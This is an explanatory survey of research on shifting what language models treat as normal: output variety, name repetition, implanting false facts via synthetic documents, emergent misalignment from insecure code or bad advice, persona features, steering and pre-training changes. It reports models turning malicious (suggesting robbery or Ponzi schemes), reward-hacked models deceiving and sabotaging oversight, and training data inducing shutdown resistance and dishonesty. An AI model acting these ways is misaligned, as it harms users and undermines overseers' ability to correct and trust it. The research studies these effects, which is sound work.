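If a transmitter switches on and adds 1.8 decibels, the background estimate absorbs half of the increase in about 46 measurements and 95 per cent in about 200. In one simulation, the transmitter stayed on for 800 measurements, and the alarm stopped before the transmission ended. Ardic and Koyuncu also tested a gate that stops updating the estimate when recent measurements are too far from it. The gate kept the alarm on, but the frozen estimate became outdated as the background drifted.

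A gradual increase in power could get past the gate. If the transmitter raised its power by 1.8 decibels over 1,200 measurements, or 0.0015 decibels per measurement, the estimate would lag behind by only 0.0015/0.015 = 0.1 decibels. The gate closes only when the smoothed difference exceeds 1 decibel, the standard deviation of the random noise in each measurement. In the main experiments, the harmless background rose nearly as fast, by 3 decibels over 2,600 measurements, so a receiver would get almost the same readings in both cases.

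Receivers can also pass learned errors to each other. In a chain of four receivers that shared their estimates without safeguards, one was out of the transmitter's range, but its estimate of the background still ended up about 0.17 decibels too high when the transmitter was on half the time.

The motors have the same problem. A worn bearing that warms a motor by 0.05 degrees a day adds about 9 degrees between January and July, almost as much as summer adds to a healthy motor. If the engineer refits her model every day to the previous 30 days, each new reading is only about 0.8 degrees above the average, well within the usual spread of 2 degrees. Comparing the motor with its own January record would reveal the change, but would also flag every healthy motor in July. Summer warms all the motors in a hall, so comparing the motor with the others there would separate bearing wear from summer heat,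 unless all their bearings are wearing out at the same rate.

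## How can a language model's sense of the normal be changed, and what changes with it?

What a language model treats as normal affects which answers it gives by default, which claims it treats as true and what sort of speaker it writes like. No single threshold controls all of these, but developers can change them through the prompt, by altering the numbers the model computes as it runs, or by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Because the same weights produce every answer, fine-tuning aimed at one kind of answer can change others.

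### Matching the variety of human answers

The obvious remedy for a chat model that repeats itself is to make it more varied, but a model can also be too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures both faults by collisions. If p_a is the probability of answer a, two independent answers to the same prompt match with probability

C = Σ p_a²

The collision ratio R is the model's C divided by the C of the people it is meant to imitate. Suppose 70 per cent of people answer yes to a survey question and the rest answer no. Two people chosen at random agree 58 per cent of the time, so their C is 0.58. A model that always answers yes has an R of 1/0.58, or about 1.7, so it is too uniform. A model that answers yes and no equally often has an R of about 0.86, so it is too varied.

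The researchers fine-tuned four chat models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group, and the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the options with the group's real answers. Before this training, three of the four models were too uniform on every survey, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four had median ratios within 10 per cent of 1.

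Programs seldom match exactly, so the researchers compared the structure of the models' solutions to programming problems with that of human solutions. Solutions from two Gemma models varied less than human ones, while those from two Qwen models varied more. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models closer to the human level of variety, so the Qwen models' solutions became less varied.

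Too little data can make things worse. The smaller Qwen model began with nearly the right variety on the surveys, but its ratio on one of them rose to 2.22 early in training before it recovered. The average difference between a fitted model's collisions and the true figure is

variance + squared bias + 2 Σ p_a b_a

where b_a is the average error in the probability of answer a. The variance adds up how much each probability would differ between models fitted to different samples. Suppose people split evenly between two answers and a model copies the proportions in a random sample of ten. The sample will usually be uneven, and any uneven split has more collisions than an even one, so C averages 0.55 instead of 0.5. The last term can be negative, for example when a model starts by spreading its probability over many answers that people rarely give. It can then stay too varied until it has seen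 enough examples.

A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee the right answers. If people say yes 70 per cent of the time and a model says yes 30 per cent of the time, both have a C of 0.58. The researchers prove that a model close enough to the human distribution must have nearly the right variety, but the reverse isn't true. They tested variety only on the kinds of task they had trained for, so the results don't show whether a model fine-tuned on surveys would write more varied stories.

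### What replaces a banned name

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* applies a similar measure to 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. The measure is how often two named characters, drawn at random from a model's stories, share a name. The study separates names that already made up at least 2 per cent of a model's characters from all others, so it can detect newly common names that a fixed list would miss.

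| Method | Collisions on the usual names | Collisions on other names | English names found in a US register |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 0.3% | 52% |
| Ban the 20 most common names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| A second model reviews the names | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Propose names, then filter them | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

The ban nearly eliminated collisions on the usual names, but models repeated other names instead. Under the ban, one Gemma model used Hemlock 44 times, and a version of it that other researchers had already trained to avoid overused phrases used Fitzwilliam 51 times. Models also used invented names. Total collisions still fell by more than three-quarters, so the ban displaced only part of the repetition, and the study's claim that such lists "do not remove slop" is too strong.

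Forbidding a list of names backfired for one model, Llama 3.3, whose collision rate rose from 2.8 to 8.1 per cent. It had used proper names in only 12 per cent of its stories, but with the list it named characters much more often and repeatedly used Zorvath and Zephyrine. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names made no significant difference across the 20 models.

In the most effective method, a model writes the story with placeholders for names, then proposes five sets of names with a probability for each. Software rejects any set containing a name that accounts for 2 per cent or more of the characters in the model's usual stories or in those written so far. If no set passes, the software picks the one with the least-used names. Placeholders and multiple proposals alone reduced collisions by 89 per cent. But without the running count of names, Elara remained one Qwen model's most common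 name throughout a run of 209 stories.

A filter that rejects common names is bound to reduce collisions on them, so the low rate for other names is better evidence that the method works. It uses 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request. It also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the old names would presumably return without the filter. The researchers don't claim that the method makes plots more varied.

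### Training on documents that assert a false fact

Developers can change what a model treats as true by training it on documents written as if a new fact were already well known. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not*, using false facts to separate the effect of the training from what the model already knew. For each fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, and a language model turned that description into news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents. They then trained Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, to predict the text of 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

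The web pages make the model less likely to mention the fact where it is irrelevant. If every training document mentions an unusual temperature for baking cakes, the data imply that documents in general mention it. Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained this way brought up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions. To prevent this, they added the web pages and started each synthetic document with a marker that the model saw but did not learn to predict.

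They implanted 24 facts, one at a time, in four groups:

| Kind of false fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

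Repeating a fact on request is weak evidence that a model has incorporated it, so the researchers tested whether the model used it in other tasks. After training a model on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. The trained models used most of the false facts in these tasks, as did a model without this training that was given a persuasive prompt. Editing particular associations in a model's weights mostly failed to produce this effect.

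The prompted model gave up the false fact much more easily than models trained on documents. The researchers told models that they had learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked them to find errors in text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Models trained on documents usually kept treating the fact as true in these tests, except when it was among the most implausible. The model trained on the inverse cube law, for example, used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a test on another model, Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning before answering made no consistent difference.

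A plausible explanation is that some false facts contradict more of what the model has learned than others do. Whether a golfer rejected an offer affects little besides a few news stories, but an inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with what the model knows about orbits, tides and spacecraft. The synthetic documents can describe some of the consequences of such a law, but not all.

The results for events after the cutoff look better than they should, because the original model already tended to agree with the false versions. Many of the true events were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false version was that they hadn't happened. A model that judges by what was likely before its cutoff would tend to agree with that version.

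### True, or merely unsurprising?

Slocum and colleagues also looked for the implanted facts in the model's representations. A linear classifier trained to separate ordinary true and false statements usually rated the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. For a harder test, they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and added 20 true facts that needed no implanting. They trained a classifier on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. It identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

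That doesn't necessarily mean the model represented the other false claims as false. When the researchers broke the classifier's direction into features, some responded to how normal a text was, for example whether it was statistically typical. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the classifier may have detected that the documents presented the claims as remarkable, rather than that the claims were false. Training on the documents could have taught the model to accept the claims and also to treat them as strange.

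*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a compromise that takes less compute. The researchers fine-tuned a model on documents that assumed various facts, stating the relevant fact in the prompt each time, to teach it to rely on facts given there. This worked better than prompting an unmodified model, but the model still abandoned the facts when challenged in longer conversations. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact held to it better.

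### Old names for birds

In the experiments with synthetic documents, the researchers chose the fact they wanted to spread, but fine-tuning can also spread something that no training example states. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and others trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America*, published in 1838. All of these names have since gone out of use. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were in the 19th century.

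The old names in the training data were evidence of the date, although the data never stated it. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model treats the speaker as a million times more likely to be a modern assistant than a 19th-century writer, and that the writer is ten times as likely as the assistant to use each old name. By Bayes' rule, six such names make the two equally likely, and ten make the writer 10,000 times as likely as the assistant. Fine-tuning doesn't perform this calculation, but it strengthens whatever in the model makes the old names more probable.

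Every example also fits a narrower explanation, that the speaker is a modern assistant who uses old names for birds. Because the examples are all about birds, they can't show which explanation should apply to a question about transport or medicine. The choice must depend partly on what the model learned earlier and how training adjusts its weights. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models, which suggests that the names alone don't determine how far it spreads. Adding modern answers to questions on other subjects would give the model evidence for the narrower explanation.

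### Insecure code

The same ambiguity can affect how a model treats the people it talks to. Betley and others trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect and also produced it by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on bad advice about cars gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

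Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. They used 44 prompts and a stricter grader than the original. The table combines their results with the original controls, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes them.

| Training data | Broad misalignment? |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | Yes |
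| Secure code | No |
| Insecure code framed as educational | No |
| Wrong advice | Yes |
| Correct advice | No |
| Insecure code, then about 200 harmless examples | No |

The educational control is the most informative. Its different results suggest that the model learned something about the speaker as well as about code, because the code's stated purpose shouldn't matter if flawed code alone caused the change. A teacher who provides an unsafe example is being helpful, while an assistant who slips the same flaw into someone's program without warning is careless or hostile.

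The amount of misalignment also depended on the training examples. Wrong advice produced more misalignment than insecure code did, although the researchers suspect the difference came from how they generated the data. The models trained on code also tended to answer with code, which the grader didn't count as misaligned. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, which more often led to absurd answers that the grader classed as incoherent. When right and wrong advice were mixed, the amount of misalignment depended on the share that was wrong.

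These training sets were artificial and consistently bad. Wang and colleagues also trained on text written by people, and found broad misalignment only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Rewarding a model for cheating on real programming tasks didn't cause broad misalignment, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight.

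### Why does bad advice spread?

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the spread of misalignment to fine-tuning eroding a model's earlier safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found just as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before the fine-tuning, that version scored 7 per cent on their misalignment test because of a few narrow kinds of answer.

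Their explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens characters the model already represents. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's representations of pre-training text, then looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice. They tested the 1,000 most promising by adding each one to the original model's representations, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most a tenth of the answers incoherent. Adding the strongest, which corresponded to what they call a toxic persona, made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

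The researchers also trained a reasoning model by reward, giving it higher scores for wrong answers without showing it any examples of them, and it still became broadly misaligned. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so the model probably already had most of what it needed to write like a malicious speaker. In its reasoning before answering, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

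Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, investigated where such features come from. They found similar features in four open-weight models, and adding individual features to models that had been behaving normally produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They then searched a million web documents from an open pre-training collection for text related to these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Villain stories are therefore a plausible but untested source of the features.

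A story can also affect an assistant if the assistant resembles one of the characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) used distinctive habits, such as talking like a pirate when someone is rude, as markers to trace which characters' behaviour a model picked up. GPT-4.1 picked up such habits to clearly different degrees from helpful characters than from dismissive, sarcastic or sabotaging ones.

### Can anyone predict the spread?

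How far a trained persona spreads to other subjects may be predictable from a few measurements. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often fine-tuned models show a persona on the subject they trained on and on other subjects. If each rate is converted to a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 98 per cent becomes about 2, plotting the second rate against the first often gives a straight line. Suppose a persona appears in 50 per cent of answers on the training subject and 2 per cent on other subjects. When it reaches 98 per cent on the training subject, it will appear in about 16 per cent of answers on other subjects if the line's slope is 0.5, and about 50 per cent if the slope is 1.

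The slope depends on which weights training can change. For an unsafe persona, it was steeper when researchers trained only the model's early layers than when they trained only later ones. The effects of the same examples can therefore spread by different amounts in the same model.

Predicting a side effect from the data alone is harder. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to build 6,575 small training sets that look ordinary but cause unexpected behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. In 63 per cent of trials, machine-learning researchers who read examples from 64 of these sets correctly picked out a behaviour that the data caused, when guessing would give 50 per cent. A leading language model scored 86 per cent on the same sets. The searches favoured data whose effects are hard to foresee, so these figures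 probably understate how well people would do with ordinary data. The paper also cites a report by Anthropic that training data about business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which the company discovered only after releasing the model.

### Steering without retraining

Steering adds a vector to a model's representations as it generates text, without changing its weights. Lepori and colleagues tested steering with the difference vectors that separate probable events from improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones. They gave small Gemma and Llama models the beginnings of 30 sentences and, as the models continued each one, added one of these vectors, multiplied by 5, to every token's representation at one layer. The table shows some of the Gemma model's continuations.

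| Beginning | No steering | Improbable | Impossible | Inconceivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone fed the child with a | spoon | pizza | snake | smile |
| Someone measured the furniture using a | tape measure | 3D scanner | telescope | word |
| Someone fixed the car with a | hammer and a screwdriver | rubber band | broken mirror | smile |

These are among the clearer examples. The model steered towards the improbable also wrote about measuring furniture with a tape measure, and the Llama model steered towards the inconceivable still wrote about hitting a ball with a bat. Some continuations contained fragments of web-page code.

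Lepori and colleagues scored each continuation by the surprisal of its first five tokens under the unsteered model. Surprisal was lowest without steering and rose in the expected order from improbable to inconceivable. But almost any large disturbance would raise surprisal, and the test did not compare the vectors with random vectors of the same length. Differences in length between the vectors could also explain the order. The examples are better evidence that the vectors push towards particular kinds of strangeness, although 30 sentence beginnings are too few to show how reliably they do so.

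Steering is easy to reverse, since its direct effect ends when the addition stops. But it applies to every token, even where the change isn't useful. Wang and colleagues had to limit its strength because larger additions made answers incoherent. Fine-tuning can confine a change to the kinds of input where it is useful, if the training examples also show where the change should not apply.

### Changing the pre-training data

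All these methods start from what a model learned in pre-training. Changing the pre-training text could alter the characters and facts that fine-tuning later draws on, but it takes far more computing. If each of the 80,000 documents in a fact-implanting run has 500 tokens, the model trains on 40 million tokens. Talkie, which was trained only on text from before 1931, used 260 billion. Implanting one fact takes roughly a thousandth of the computing used to train Talkie, even though the Llama model in the fact experiments is over five times as large.

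Changing the pretraining data affects a model much more broadly than fine-tuning does, but the effects are harder to interpret. The texts used to train talkie and its modern twin differ in subject and quality as well as date, so it's hard to attribute a particular difference between the models to any one of these.

Experiments with tiny models allow more control. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* used an invented language in which the exact probability of every next token was known. Models of about 6 million parameters were trained on it from scratch, 100 at each of 100 amounts of text. With the least text, the models' output was too varied. With more, it became too uniform, and only larger amounts brought it towards the right level of variety. The amount of text was the only planned difference, but the models are too small to show how a change in pre-training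 would affect a chatbot's characters or beliefs.

The following table compares the methods, using the experiments above for costs and side effects.

| Method | Cost | Reach | Durability | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering proposed names | 3.3 times the tokens | Character names | Lasts while the filter runs | More invented names |
| Steering | Access to internal numbers | Every token during use | Ends when switched off | Incoherence at high strength |
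| Fine-tuning on human answers | About 3,000 examples for the surveys | Tested only on similar tasks | Until later training changes it | Less variety if there are too few examples |
| Synthetic documents | 40,000 per fact, plus web pages | Related tasks and reasoning | Resists argument if the fact is plausible | Can intrude on unrelated answers |
| New pre-training text | Billions of tokens | Potentially everything the model learns | Later training can still change it | Other differences between the texts |

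To test whether emergent misalignment depends on villain stories, researchers could pre-train one model without them and a control model with the same amount of randomly chosen text removed, then fine-tune both on the same bad advice. Even if removing the stories prevented the misalignment, it might leave the model worse at writing fiction or recognising manipulation. Wang and colleagues repaired misaligned models with only about 200 harmless examples, so removing the stories would have to prevent much more than this one failure to be worthwhile.

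A model's behaviour can still change after pre-training. OLMo 3 lost about two-thirds of its variety in post-training, and 40,000 synthetic documents were enough to replace some facts Llama had learned from its original text. A false inverse cube law of gravity was harder to establish, probably because so much of the pre-training text supports the real law, including many passages that never state it.
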